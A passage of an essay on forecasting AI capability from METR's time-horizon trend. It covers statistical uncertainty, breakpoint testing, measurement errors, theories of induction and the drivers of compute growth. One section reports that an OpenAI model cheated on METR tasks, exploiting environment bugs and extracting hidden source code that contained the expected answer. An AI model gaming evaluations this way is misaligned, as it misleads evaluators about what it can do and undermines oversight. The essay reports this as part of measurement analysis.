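METR scores every system on the same tasks, so if the suite happens to contain unusually easy four-hour tasks, every system near that level will look too capable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the errors as "highly correlated between models" and reports an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they could complete.

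The forecast interval estimates error from the scatter around the line, so it doesn't include error shared by all the systems, which shifts the points together. The five systems may share much of their error. METR's confidence intervals for their horizons correspond to standard errors of 0.37 to 0.54 doublings, yet the systems lie only about 0.31 doublings from the line. Shared error would explain this smaller scatter, but with five systems it could also be chance.

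METR's researchers concluded from the correlation that they could trust the slope more than any single horizon. They were right about slopes measured on one suite, but a forecast of 50 hours can't be checked on that suite because none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours. METR had to build a new suite, and changing suites can shift the results substantially, which the formula doesn't account for. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, or 0.63 doublings, which is twice the $s$ of the fitted line.

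Published intervals often cover only one of the relevant uncertainties. METR's 2025 paper gave a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. That interval comes from resampling tasks and runs while keeping the same systems, so it shows how much the result might change with other tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, instead resamples the systems 10,000 times and states that its bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's task sample. In either case, the uncertainty left out can be large even when the published interval is narrow.

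The five systems also have common causes. Anthropic built three and OpenAI built two, and both companies were training their models to reason step by step. If one advance in training lifts several consecutive systems above the trend, they count as several observations in the formula but carry little more information than one. In a long series where neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error of the slope is about 1.7 times what the usual formula gives. The five errors here alternate between too low and too high, so they show no sign of clustering on one side of the trend, but five points would be unlikely to reveal it.

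These systems are also not a random sample. When METR revised its estimates, it skipped models that had been far from the frontier at release. On its page of current measurements, METR warns readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models. It prioritises evaluations relevant to risk from autonomous AI, and sometimes measures a model out of curiosity. In May 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

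Trend lines fitted only to record-setting systems have a further bias, because a system can set a record by being better or by being overestimated. If two equally capable systems each have an independent measurement error as large as the scatter of the five, the higher measurement will be about 13% too high on average. With four such systems, the highest will be about 25% too high. This bias wouldn't change the slope if it stayed constant, but it grows if more companies compete for the record each year, which makes the trend look steeper than it is.

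Another common rule biases the slope the other way. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's fitting rule and leaves out systems with estimated horizons above 16 hours. This is reasonable because METR considers such estimates unreliable. But when a system's true horizon is close to 16 hours, the rule drops it if the estimate is too high and keeps it if the estimate is too low, which flattens the recent end of the line.

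All of this assumes a straight line. The rival curves that fit METR's data about equally well give dates years apart for when horizons reach one month, and calculating $s$ and $S_{xx}$ more carefully does not make the interval account for that difference.

### A long window or a short one

Using more history can narrow the interval. If systems appear at a steady rate, doubling the length of the window doubles their number and spreads them over twice the time, which reduces the standard error of the slope by a factor of 2.8. This holds only if the same process was at work throughout the longer window.

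In an invented example, horizons double every six months for two years and then every three months for another two. Developers release a frontier system every two months, and each measurement has a random error as large as the scatter of METR's five systems. A forecaster who doesn't know about the change fits a line and predicts the horizon one year after the last system. The fast pace continues during that year.

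| Window used | Systems | Systematic error | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 25 | 3.9 times too low | factor of 1.3 |
| Last two years | 13 | none | factor of 1.3 |
| Last six months | 4 | none | factor of 2.1 |

The four-year window gives a precise but badly wrong forecast. The six-month window is right on average, but its forecasts vary so much that a single one is nearly useless. The forecaster also has to estimate $s$ from only four systems, and a 95% interval would typically extend a factor of 26 in each direction, compared with 1.9 for the two-year window.

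If the pace had never changed, the four-year window would have been the best of the three. So a forecaster needs a view on whether and when the pace changed to choose a window well. A forecaster who prefers recent systems without such a view resembles Hume's drunkard, who feared drink only while his companion's death was fresh in his mind.

Estimates based on very short windows can vary widely. In February 2026, after METR had added several new systems, akimakimov refitted the trend for state-of-the-art systems since 2024 in *AGI Progress Journal* and got a doubling time of 100 days, slightly slower than the earlier estimate of 89. akimakimov's estimate from the same chart that day, using only the last six months, was 45.5 days. Over a year, a 100-day doubling time means growth by a factor of about 13, and a 45.5-day doubling time means a factor of about 260.

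### Testing for a breakpoint

A breakpoint is a date at which the slope of a trend is held to have changed. The usual model bends a line at a date $\tau$:

$$y = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t - \tau)$$

The slope is $b$ before $\tau$ and $b + c$ afterwards. If we choose $\tau$ before looking at the data, we can test for a break by fitting the line with and without the bend and checking whether the bend reduces the squared errors by more than chance would. At the 5% level, this test finds a break in only about one in twenty series that have none.

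People usually choose the date by looking at the chart, noticing where it seems to bend and testing for a break there. Random errors make almost every series look bent somewhere, and this procedure picks the date where they look most like a break. If the possible dates amounted to ten independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so hundreds of candidate dates don't amount to hundreds of independent tests, but the false-alarm rate is still well above 5%.

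Dropping the older systems has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Someone who sees a bend in 2024 and then fits a line "since 2024" has used the data to choose a breakpoint. If they compute an interval as though they had fixed the starting date in advance, it will be too narrow.

Epoch AI looked for a break in the trend of its Capabilities Index, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. It tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted a line that bends at each one, and kept the date with the smallest total squared error, April 8, 2024. The index rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it.

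Epoch compared this bent line with a single straight line using the Akaike information criterion, counting the break date as a parameter. The straight line scored 48.8 and the bent line 43.6. The difference of 5.2 gives a ratio of $e^{5.2/2}$, or about 13.5, in favour of the bend. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises parameters more heavily, gave a smaller ratio of 5.7.

Both ratios are probably somewhat too high, because the standard penalty for an additional parameter is too small for a break date. If there was no break, the date has no true value, so searching thousands of dates for the best one can improve the fit by chance more than one additional parameter usually would.

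Epoch also drew 2,000 random samples from its data and repeated the comparison. The bent line had the better Akaike score in 90% of them, so the bend does not depend on one or two models. This does not mean that the bend is 90% likely to be real, since every sample comes from the same 17 records. If chance had produced the bend in those records, it would appear in most of the samples too.

Resampling shows more clearly how little the data determine the details. The 90% interval for the date of the speed-up runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and its size could be anything from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. A forecaster who says that progress "doubled in April 2024" claims far more precision than the analysis supports. The estimate of the slower early slope also depends on weak measurements, because few benchmarks cover the older models. GPT-4's score is 126, with an interval of 115 to 133, which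 is wider than two years of growth at the early rate.

Epoch's interval for the break ends before the first reasoning models were released, even though most people explain the break by saying that developers began to train models to reason. OpenAI released those first models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024, three weeks after the interval ended. The record on the index had already risen from 127.3 to 132.3 between April 9 and May 24 of that year.

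Part of this mismatch may arise because Epoch's model requires its two lines to meet at the break. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth, the second line has to start climbing earlier to reach the later points, because the model doesn't allow a jump. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI divided the models by type instead of searching for a break. It found that the record among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The starting date comes from an event outside the series, which removes most of the problem of searching, but someone still chose that event after seeing that progress had sped up.

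Epoch AI also acknowledges that a single breakpoint is a simplification and that real accelerations may be more gradual. In the April 2024 analysis, it compared the bent line only with a straight one, so the result is evidence that the pace changed, but not that it changed on a particular day.

### Did the faster growth since 2024 hold up?

The best way to guard against a trend break picked to fit existing data is to test it on new data. METR's series includes some, because METR's researchers mentioned the possible acceleration in March 2025 and then kept measuring.

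The six or so systems from 2024 had a doubling time of 143 days, compared with 207 days for the whole series. Readers had good reason to suspect that this period was chosen because it happened to show fast growth. If the faster growth had been due to chance, later systems should have fallen back towards the 207-day trend.

On METR's original task suite, newer systems made the trend since 2024 steeper, with a doubling time of 109 days by the end of 2025. That figure is a better test of how the newer systems affected the trend than the widely quoted 89 days, because METR got the 89 by changing the tasks as well as adding systems.

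Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes on the original suite in February 2025. If horizons doubled every 207 days, the best system nine months later should have reached about 140 minutes. If they doubled every 143 days, it should have reached about 210 minutes. METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 289. The faster rate came closer to the record set by Claude Opus 4.5, but that system's confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes and included both predictions. The evidence for acceleration comes from many systems lying above the old trend line, not from any single system.

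The Epoch index supports the same conclusion. When Epoch ran its search on METR's horizons, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The two series share many systems, so they are not independent evidence about AI developers' progress. But they use different tests, so the speed-up is less likely to be only a quirk of METR's tasks.

According to Faisal, METR's November 2026 update, which used much longer tasks, found that horizons were still doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The pace Kinniment and colleagues found thus seems about the same as the 109 days on the original suite and the 118 days for the five systems above. Together, these results make it much more likely than not that growth has been faster since 2024 than before. They are much weaker evidence of how much faster, and a forecast depends heavily on that.

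By then METR had reported another possible break, a doubling of Anthropic's pace around October 2025. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. METR estimated that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.3 to 3, based partly on three unreleased models.

METR had other evidence besides the slope, including interviews and data on how Anthropic trains its models. But the curve fit for the new break is a steeper line through a few recent points, as it was for the 2024 break in early 2025, and later systems may or may not confirm it. Later systems did confirm the 2024 break, which is some reason to take the new one seriously. But a forecaster who accepts the new break must set aside most of the systems that made the 2024 trend convincing and fit a new trend to the few that remain. An interval fitted to those few would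 also not allow for another break, even though the last two came only about eighteen months apart.

### The newest systems are the worst measured

In METR's series, unlike most, recent observations are less reliable than old ones, because the tasks are too easy to measure the strongest systems well. The recent observations also have the most influence on the slope. Of the five systems in the worked example, Claude Opus 4.5 is the furthest from the average date and accounts for 55% of $S_{xx}$. Removing it would raise the forecast for a year later from 50 hours to 101, while removing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the earliest of the five, would lower it to 35.

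The first problem is that METR has no measured human time for 29% of its tasks, and these are all among the longer ones. The suite includes 66 tasks that take less than a minute and 162 that take longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR measured human times for only 96 of the longer tasks. METR uses estimates for the other 41%, including 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

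In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein gave Filan an example. The task is to find two inputs that produce the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for condensing data into a short code. Rein believed that nobody had completed it under timed conditions and that METR had only estimated how long it would take.

METR compared its estimates of task length with measured times where it had both, and concluded that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Even a single person's measured time is within a factor of three only 80% of the time. Because errors are this large, METR thinks the lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated.

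There is also an error in the opposite direction, because METR averages the times from successful human attempts only. In the 2025 paper, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the others. Those who failed might have needed much longer, so leaving them out probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Rein told Filan that he would like to use the failures too, but that METR would need more people to attempt each task.

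METR estimates that correcting for errors in task length might lower frontier horizons by around 30%, but this estimate is itself an extrapolation. METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a suite without noise. The same correction barely changed the horizons of systems older than Claude Opus 4.5. If these results are roughly right, the error grows over time and some of the recent acceleration is an artefact.

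The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had the same pattern. METR's fitting procedure penalized steep success curves, which made every curve too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizon for weak systems and raised it for strong ones by up to about 20%, so the whole trend was too steep. If the mistake raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and didn't affect the other four systems in the worked example, correcting it would lengthen the doubling time from 118 to 136 days and lower the forecast for a year later from 50 to 32 hours.

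For the strongest systems, better performance can even lower the measured time horizon. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This hypothetical system is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Failures on very long tasks would normally limit this effect, but the suite has too few of them. Rein called the measurement for this system "extremely noisy," Lee reports.

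By the summer of 2026, the result could depend on a scoring rule. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had run in its standard setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

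| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | |

Claude Opus 4.5 had reached a horizon of 320 minutes about seven months earlier. From that starting point, these three horizons correspond to doubling times of around 200 days, 57 days and less than 38 days. A forecaster could use the newer system alone to argue either that growth had returned to its pre-2024 pace or that it had become several times faster.

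METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable because a model that cheats has not done the task. But the model might have been able to solve it without cheating, so this rule can understate what the model can do. Discarding these attempts avoids assuming that the model would have either failed or succeeded, but it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading systems, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a reasonable way to judge one system with poor data, but the judgment is not new evidence for the trend, because METR used the trend to reach it.

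## Must the cause of a trend be known before it is projected?

Some critics of AI forecasting would reject METR's use of the long-term trend to judge GPT-5.6 Sol. They hold that a trend is no evidence about the future unless we know what causes it, and some call it mysticism to extrapolate without a causal explanation.

The best argument for requiring a known cause is that trends can contradict one another. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026, a factor of 300 in three years. At that rate, it would reach $9 trillion in 2029 and $2.7 quadrillion in 2032. But world output is about $111 trillion, and at its usual growth of 3 to 4% a year it would be below $150 trillion in 2032. At least one of these trends can't continue, and we can't tell which from the charts alone. We expect the revenue trend to break because of what we know about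 companies and economies.

Projected revenue does not show that Anthropic is about to automate all human work, even if nothing else could produce that much revenue. Nobody concludes that a sandwich chain with $4 billion in sales and 16% annual growth will invent a superhuman machine, although at that rate its sales would pass today's world output in about seventy years.

An unexplained trend is still some evidence, so "no evidence at all" is too strong. Someone who has seen METR's chart can predict the next system's time horizon better than someone who hasn't, who would have no reason to expect hours rather than seconds or years. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from a cycle of about eighteen years without knowing what causes an eclipse. Even Anthropic's revenue kept up with its trend for a while. Reuters reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, somewhat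 more than the three-year trend implied. So an unexplained trend can be a useful guide over a short distance, but the chart doesn't show how far ahead it can be trusted.

### Facts instead of rules

Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that facts about the subject determine how far we may project a pattern, and that each fact justifies inductions only within its own domain. He thinks that every universal rule of the kind philosophers had usually looked for, such as "some As are B, therefore all As are B," fails somewhere. Marie Curie examined a few specks of radium chloride and inferred the crystal form of all radium chloride. Under that rule, she could also have inferred, absurdly, that all samples are as small as hers. Her inference about crystal form was sound because crystallographers had already established Haüy's principle, that each crystalline substance generally has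 one characteristic form, whereas no such principle exists for the size of samples.

A forecaster who accepts this theory doesn't necessarily need many observations, since Curie needed only one substance in tiny amounts. Nor does the forecaster necessarily need to know the cause, since Haüy's principle describes how crystals behave without explaining why. The principle gives critics a definite claim to attack, because, as Norton says in *Small-e empiricism Defined and Defended* (2025), denying Curie's inference is tantamount to denying the principle.

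Norton also gives the example of continuing the series 1, 3, 5, 7. The next number is 9 if these are the odd numbers, 11 if they are the odd primes with 1 included, and 2 if they are the decimal digits of 359/2645. Without background facts, there is no correct next number. But these numbers are also the relative distances that a falling body covers in successive equal units of time, and Galileo knew that the ratios of these distances stay the same whatever unit of time one uses. If the unit is twice as long, the distances become 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11, or 4, 12 and 20, which are again in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5.

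Very few series have this property. If $d(t)$ is the distance covered during the $t$-th unit of time, the only laws that have it are

$$d(t) \propto t^p - (t-1)^p$$

for some positive number $p$. One measured ratio then settles everything. The body falls three times as far in the second unit as in the first, so $2^p - 1 = 3$ and $p = 2$, which gives the odd numbers without end. Galileo could not have proved this in general, but Norton thinks he probably noticed that the simple alternatives fail. With the right background fact, two data points are enough for an unlimited extrapolation.

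AI forecasters would need a comparable fact. For example, if time horizons always grew by the same factor over periods of equal length, the curve would be exponential, and two accurate measurements would determine it. Nobody has established that they do, and the uneven growth in METR's measurements since GPT-4 is evidence against it.

The theory also distinguishes two ways a forecast can go wrong. If every winter in some place has been snowy and the climate is stable, it is reasonable to predict snow next winter, and if none falls, that is just bad luck. If the climate is warming, the same record no longer justifies the prediction, and anyone who makes it has made a mistake even if it snows. Norton argued in *A Material Theory of Induction* that we can control the risk of an induction by investigating the facts behind it. For AI, this means finding out whether the conditions that produced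 the trend will still hold on the forecast date.

### Do the licensing facts need support too?

*Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* describes Thomas Kelly's suggestion for attacking the theory, which is to look for inductions that seem rational even though nobody has any background knowledge about the subject. Most people would bet that 32 comes next in an unlabelled series such as 2, 4, 8, 16, but they are probably relying on the background assumption that someone has set them a puzzle. If they learned that the numbers came from a lottery machine, they would stop expecting 32.

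A more common objection is that the licensing facts are themselves general claims that go beyond what anyone has observed. They need inductive support too, which requires further licensing facts, and this seems to lead back to Hume's circle or to an endless regress.

Skeels's *A Tale of Two Nortons* sets out a version of the theory in which the regress ends with facts, because facts, unlike beliefs, do not need justification. A fact that nobody knows could then make a trend safe to project. This may be right as an account of logic, but it does not help a forecaster work out which trends are safe.

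Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, accepts that the facts need support but argues that the regress is harmless. He gives the example of our confidence that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, which rests on the conservation of energy. In a lecture of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann Helmholtz supported that law with evidence from falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries, and each of these cases rested on its own experiments. Tracing the support further back leads to more ordinary physics. Some of the support is mutual, but Norton says that circularity is a problem only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the answer undetermined.

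Norton makes this argument about mature sciences, and AI forecasting is not one. One reason to expect time horizons to keep rising is that developers will keep using more computing power. Investors will fund this because they expect more capable systems to earn the money back. But that expectation assumes that horizons will keep rising, so the argument is circular. By Norton's test, this circle is harmful because it leaves the outcome open. Growth could continue if investors expect it to, or slow if they doubt it and withhold their money. To decide between these outcomes, a forecaster needs evidence from outside the circle, such as what customers already pay or which data centres are already under construction.

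### Comparing mechanisms

Daniel Steel discussed a similar problem, which he calls the extrapolator's circle, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. For example, researchers give a chemical to rats to find out whether it is dangerous to people. The result is useful only if the chemical works the same way in both species. But if the researchers already knew how it works in people, they wouldn't need the rats.

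He answers that researchers can establish the similarity while knowing much less about people than they learn about rats from the experiment. They first trace the mechanism in the animal, step by step. Then they compare it with the human mechanism only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. They can often skip the early steps, because an early difference that matters will also show up in later steps.

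Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by moulds that grow on food. It causes liver cancer in rats at low doses but hardly affects mice. In both animals the liver turns aflatoxin into a reactive compound that can damage DNA, but mice have an enzyme that neutralizes this compound very effectively. Researchers found that the human liver neutralizes it less well than the mouse liver does, which makes the rat a better guide than the mouse to the effect on humans. They learned this without exposing anyone to aflatoxin and waiting for tumours.

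This method is hard to apply to future AI systems because they don't exist yet. Forecasters can observe some early steps, such as orders for chips and the construction of data centres, but Steel's shortcut relies on the late steps, where differences in any earlier step show up. A forecaster who sees that next year's data centres are ten times larger still doesn't know whether developers will have enough suitable training data to use them, or whether the resulting system will get better at the tasks in question. Small training runs with the new methods can provide some of this evidence, though applying their results to larger runs is another extrapolation.

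Similar mechanisms support some conclusions better than others. The comparison of livers is good evidence that aflatoxin causes cancer in people, but weaker evidence of how many cases a given dose will cause. Similarly, we may know enough about training to expect that more computing power will improve AI systems, but not enough to derive a doubling time.

### A fund that has always paid

A parable from the debate about AI risk describes a fraudulent investment fund. Everyone who has withdrawn money after two years has received 144% of what they put in, a return of 20% a year. The fund's spokesman says the empirical prediction is that the next investors will also receive 144%, and that anyone who doubts this is relying on theories about the manager's hidden motives.

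The reply is that the spokesman also relies on a theory, since nobody has observed the next investors' returns or that past payouts lead to future ones. The manager may be investing well, or he may be paying early investors with later investors' money to attract more, and both explanations predict the payouts so far. If only one in a hundred funds offering steady 20% returns is honest, and both honest and fraudulent funds pay in full for the first two years, then two years of full payment leave the chance that this fund is honest at one in a hundred. We have to judge the fund by other knowledge, such as how rarely anyone earns 20% every year and how often such schemes turn out to be frauds.

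The spokesman is also wrong to claim that his prediction is more scientific because it is more definite. He says the next investors will certainly get their money, while his critic says only that the fund has perhaps a 50% chance of collapsing within two years. The spokesman's prediction is easier to refute, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true, just as someone who says that a coin always lands heads isn't a better scientist than someone who says it is fair.

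Critics call the parable a caricature, because a real empiricist would look up normal investment returns and the history of fraud instead of studying one fund's payouts. This is a fair complaint about the spokesman, but it supports the parable's main point, since the evidence that exposes the fund comes from outside the series of payouts. Others point out that simple rules work in some domains. For example, proportions in a large random sample usually resemble those in the population. Norton would agree and add that the rule works because of a fact about the sample, that it was drawn at random.

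Simple extrapolation is sometimes the best anyone can do. Physicists have measured the same mass for the electron for about a century, and they expect the same value next year. They know of no parts inside an electron that could rearrange and no theory that predicts a change. An AI capability trend is different because it results from decisions about money, chips, data and research, all of which we know can change.

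The fund is also a poor model of AI progress in one way. A fraud of this kind must collapse because each payout increases the amount the manager needs from new investors, and nobody has shown that AI progress has a comparable flaw. Growth in spending comes closest, since each increase brings developers closer to the limit of what anyone can pay.

### What drives AI progress?

The main inputs are computing power, money, better algorithms and training data. Epoch AI published the following estimates in 2024. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word.

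| Input | Estimate | Foreseeable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the largest models | grows 4- to 5-fold a year | electricity and chip production |
| Cost of the largest training runs | grows 2.4-fold a year | what developers can raise or earn |
| Compute needed for the same performance | halves about every 8 months | good ideas may get harder to find |
| Public text written by people | about 300 trillion tokens | developers use all of it between 2026 and 2032 |

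Compute has grown faster than cost because chips improved and developers trained for longer. Algorithms have also improved, halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months. Over a year, that is equivalent to having 2.8 times as much compute, or 11 to 14 times as much when combined with the growth in compute itself.

Some of the limits can be calculated. If the largest training run cost $1 billion and this cost kept growing 2.4-fold a year, it would reach $80 billion after five years and $1.1 trillion, or about 1% of today's world output, after eight. Epoch AI judged in 2024 that by 2030 developers could probably train a model with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, with electricity and chips as the tightest constraints. A forecaster therefore has a reason to expect compute to keep growing until about 2030, but that reason does not extend to 2040.

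These figures mostly cover the period before reasoning models. Since then, developers have moved a growing share of compute into reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning compute can grow very quickly while it is a small part of the total, and one informal estimate puts its recent growth at about tenfold a year. Once it makes up much of the total, it can grow only as fast as total compute, or about fourfold a year. If developers eventually buy most of the chips the world produces, further growth will depend on better hardware, which improves only about 1.5-fold a year.

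### From inputs to time horizons

To use these facts in a forecast, one also needs a connection between the inputs and the time horizon. One attempt at a mechanism treats a long task as a series of subtasks. A system fails the whole task if it fails any one of them. If it fails each subtask with probability $\lambda$, its chance of completing a task with $n$ subtasks is

$$p = (1-\lambda)^n,$$

and this falls to one half when $n$ is about $0.69/\lambda$. A system that fails 2% of subtasks completes half of all tasks with 34 subtasks. If it fails only 1%, it completes half of those with 69. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon, so a steady doubling time for horizons means that developers keep halving the failure rate in equal periods.

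The philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant failure rate fits METR's data reasonably well. With a constant failure rate, a system should succeed 6% of the time on tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, whereas METR's logistic curve with $\beta = 1$ gives 20%. One could test this difference, but for the strongest systems that requires many tasks much longer than their horizon, which METR's older suite didn't have.

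The proposed explanation for why the failure rate would keep halving is that systems learn subtasks from examples, and developers have provided exponentially more examples each year. The horizon might then follow a power law, in which multiplying the training data by a fixed factor always multiplies the horizon by another fixed factor. Projecting the horizon from training data rather than from the date resembles using Wright's law rather than Moore's law. Moore's law relates progress in chips to the calendar. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time its makers double the total number they have ever made. Forecasts from Wright's law would therefore account for a slowdown in production, unlike forecasts from Moore's law.

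The table below shows what such a power law would imply. It assumes that horizons have doubled every 131 days, METR's estimate for systems released since 2023, because the relevant training grew tenfold a year. It leaves out improvements in algorithms.

| Growth in relevant training | Growth in horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 6.9-fold a year | 131 days |
| 4-fold a year | 3.2-fold a year | 218 days |
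| 1.5-fold a year | 1.4-fold a year | 2 years |

The past trend is the same in all three rows, and a forecaster who extends it by date would always use the first row. Someone who knows the power law could predict the slowdown before it appears in any measurement.

But nobody has established this law. Researchers can't easily count training data now that developers generate so much of it through reinforcement learning. The account also doesn't explain well why systems succeed more often when they get more time to reason, without any new training. The person who proposed the law was unsure that data was the right variable and expected horizons to grow more slowly quite soon. METR's November 2026 update doesn't show that slowdown yet. Still, this kind of account could justify a longer extrapolation, because its failure would be informative. If growth in reinforcement learning slowed and growth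 in horizons didn't, either the power law would be wrong or something else would be driving progress.

### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

An account based on training examples mostly covers tasks that developers already train systems to do. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that for tasks AI systems can't do, one should estimate how hard the task is and what resources it requires, instead of starting from past performance. Erdil thinks extrapolation often works better for predicting the rate of progress on tasks that systems can already do to some extent.

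Erdil gives several examples of people who assumed that future systems would be improved versions of current ones. A 2016 table of what AI could do didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years, assuming that it would affect about 4.6% of tasks and make them about 15% cheaper. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for better language models, but it leaves out everything the models of 2024 couldn't do.

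These mistakes are about which tasks AI will do, and nobody made them by extrapolating measurements. So they are weak evidence about whether METR's trend in software tasks will continue. They are a stronger reason for caution when using that trend to predict what AI will do in other kinds of work.

Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do these tasks with limited resources. He estimates that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about $10^{24}$ operations. The largest training runs already exceed that. He argues that developers lack an algorithm that learns as well as the brain does. Evolution produced one, and physical limits imply that this took fewer than $10^{45}$ operations.

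He then roughly estimates when people might find such an algorithm. He puts the total compute used in AI so far at between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ operations and assumes the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range from that total up to $10^{45}$. If the total grows 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, it covers three of these ranges. Starting from $10^{30}$, there are fifteen ranges, which gives a 20% chance of success. Starting from $10^{26}$, there are nineteen, which gives 16%. Erdil halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He considers this too low because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

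The 10% figure depends heavily on the assumption that every tenfold range is equally likely, which no measurement supports. The method also relies on extrapolation, because a 1,000-fold increase in five years requires compute to keep growing about fourfold a year. Its advantage is that forecasters can estimate the resources a task needs before any system makes progress on it, when a performance chart would show only zeros.

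### When one driver replaces another

A serious objection to forecasting from known causes is that even careful analysis can be systematically too pessimistic. People who study a particular driver of progress often predict correctly that it will run out, but wrongly conclude that progress will slow. A new driver appears and the overall trend continues. Forecasters make this mistake because known obstacles are easy to list, while the ways around them are often not yet known. On this view, a forecaster should give some weight to the trend itself even when every known driver of it has a limit.

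Moore's law is the standard example. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a finding that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, while chips continued to improve at roughly the same pace. Companies kept up that pace by putting about eighteen times as much effort into the research, an increase of about 7% a year for 43 years. A forecaster who knew only that each improvement was getting harder would have wrongly predicted a slowdown. The curve alone, though, would not have shown that the trend depended on ever greater effort.

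In Thorstad's other example, world population, the trend did not last. Population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite in 2026. But the growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since. One difference between the two cases is that thousands of engineers were paid to keep chips improving, while no comparable effort went into keeping population growth high. Organized effort like the engineers' is probably the best reason, if there is one, to expect new drivers to replace old ones. AI research clearly has such an effort now, though it depends on money that could run out.

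It is unclear whether we can project that new drivers will keep replacing old ones, because METR's series contains few instances of this. The clearest is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which supplied the second component of Ge and colleagues' model. A longer history of AI would supply more cases, but people choose those cases in hindsight. They remember Moore's law because it lasted, and rarely count the trends that ended when their first driver did.

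Even if new drivers kept appearing, the trend line would stay straight only if they arrived on time. Suppose major advances come at random, on average once every three years. The chance of none in the next three years is then 37%, and the chance of none in the next six is 14%. AI research has had such gaps. Funding and interest collapsed from about 1974 to 1980 and again from about 1987 to 2000, although computers kept getting better at chess throughout.

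The replacement driver in 2024 didn't preserve the old trend either, because horizons began to double much faster. A forecaster who had extended the earlier line, expecting a new driver to continue it, would have correctly predicted the new driver but underestimated the rate. So the argument from successive drivers supports continued AI improvement much better than it supports any particular doubling time. To predict a date, a forecaster would have to name the likely next driver, estimate how much it could add, and say when developers will be able to use it. Other people could then check whether that driver arrives.

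## How long should an unexplained trend be expected to last?

A forecaster who can't name the next driver of AI progress still needs some idea of how long the trend will last. The blogger Scott Alexander offered one in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* in May 2026. He agrees that every exponential eventually flattens, but doesn't accept this as a reason to expect the trend to flatten now.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will level off is to understand the process behind it. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can forecast when an epidemic will level off. For people who treat AI progress as a complete mystery, he proposes Lindy's law, that a process will continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so it has lasted seven years, and he calculates a 22% chance that it will end within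 the next two.

### Where the 22% comes from

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) traces the law's name to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who took it from an anecdote about comedians' careers. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same rule separately when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, eight years after it was built. *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997) explains that he had no special knowledge of East-West relations and no reason to think he had come at a special time, so he assumed he was seeing the Wall at a random moment in its existence. This gave a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life, and so that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit, within that range.

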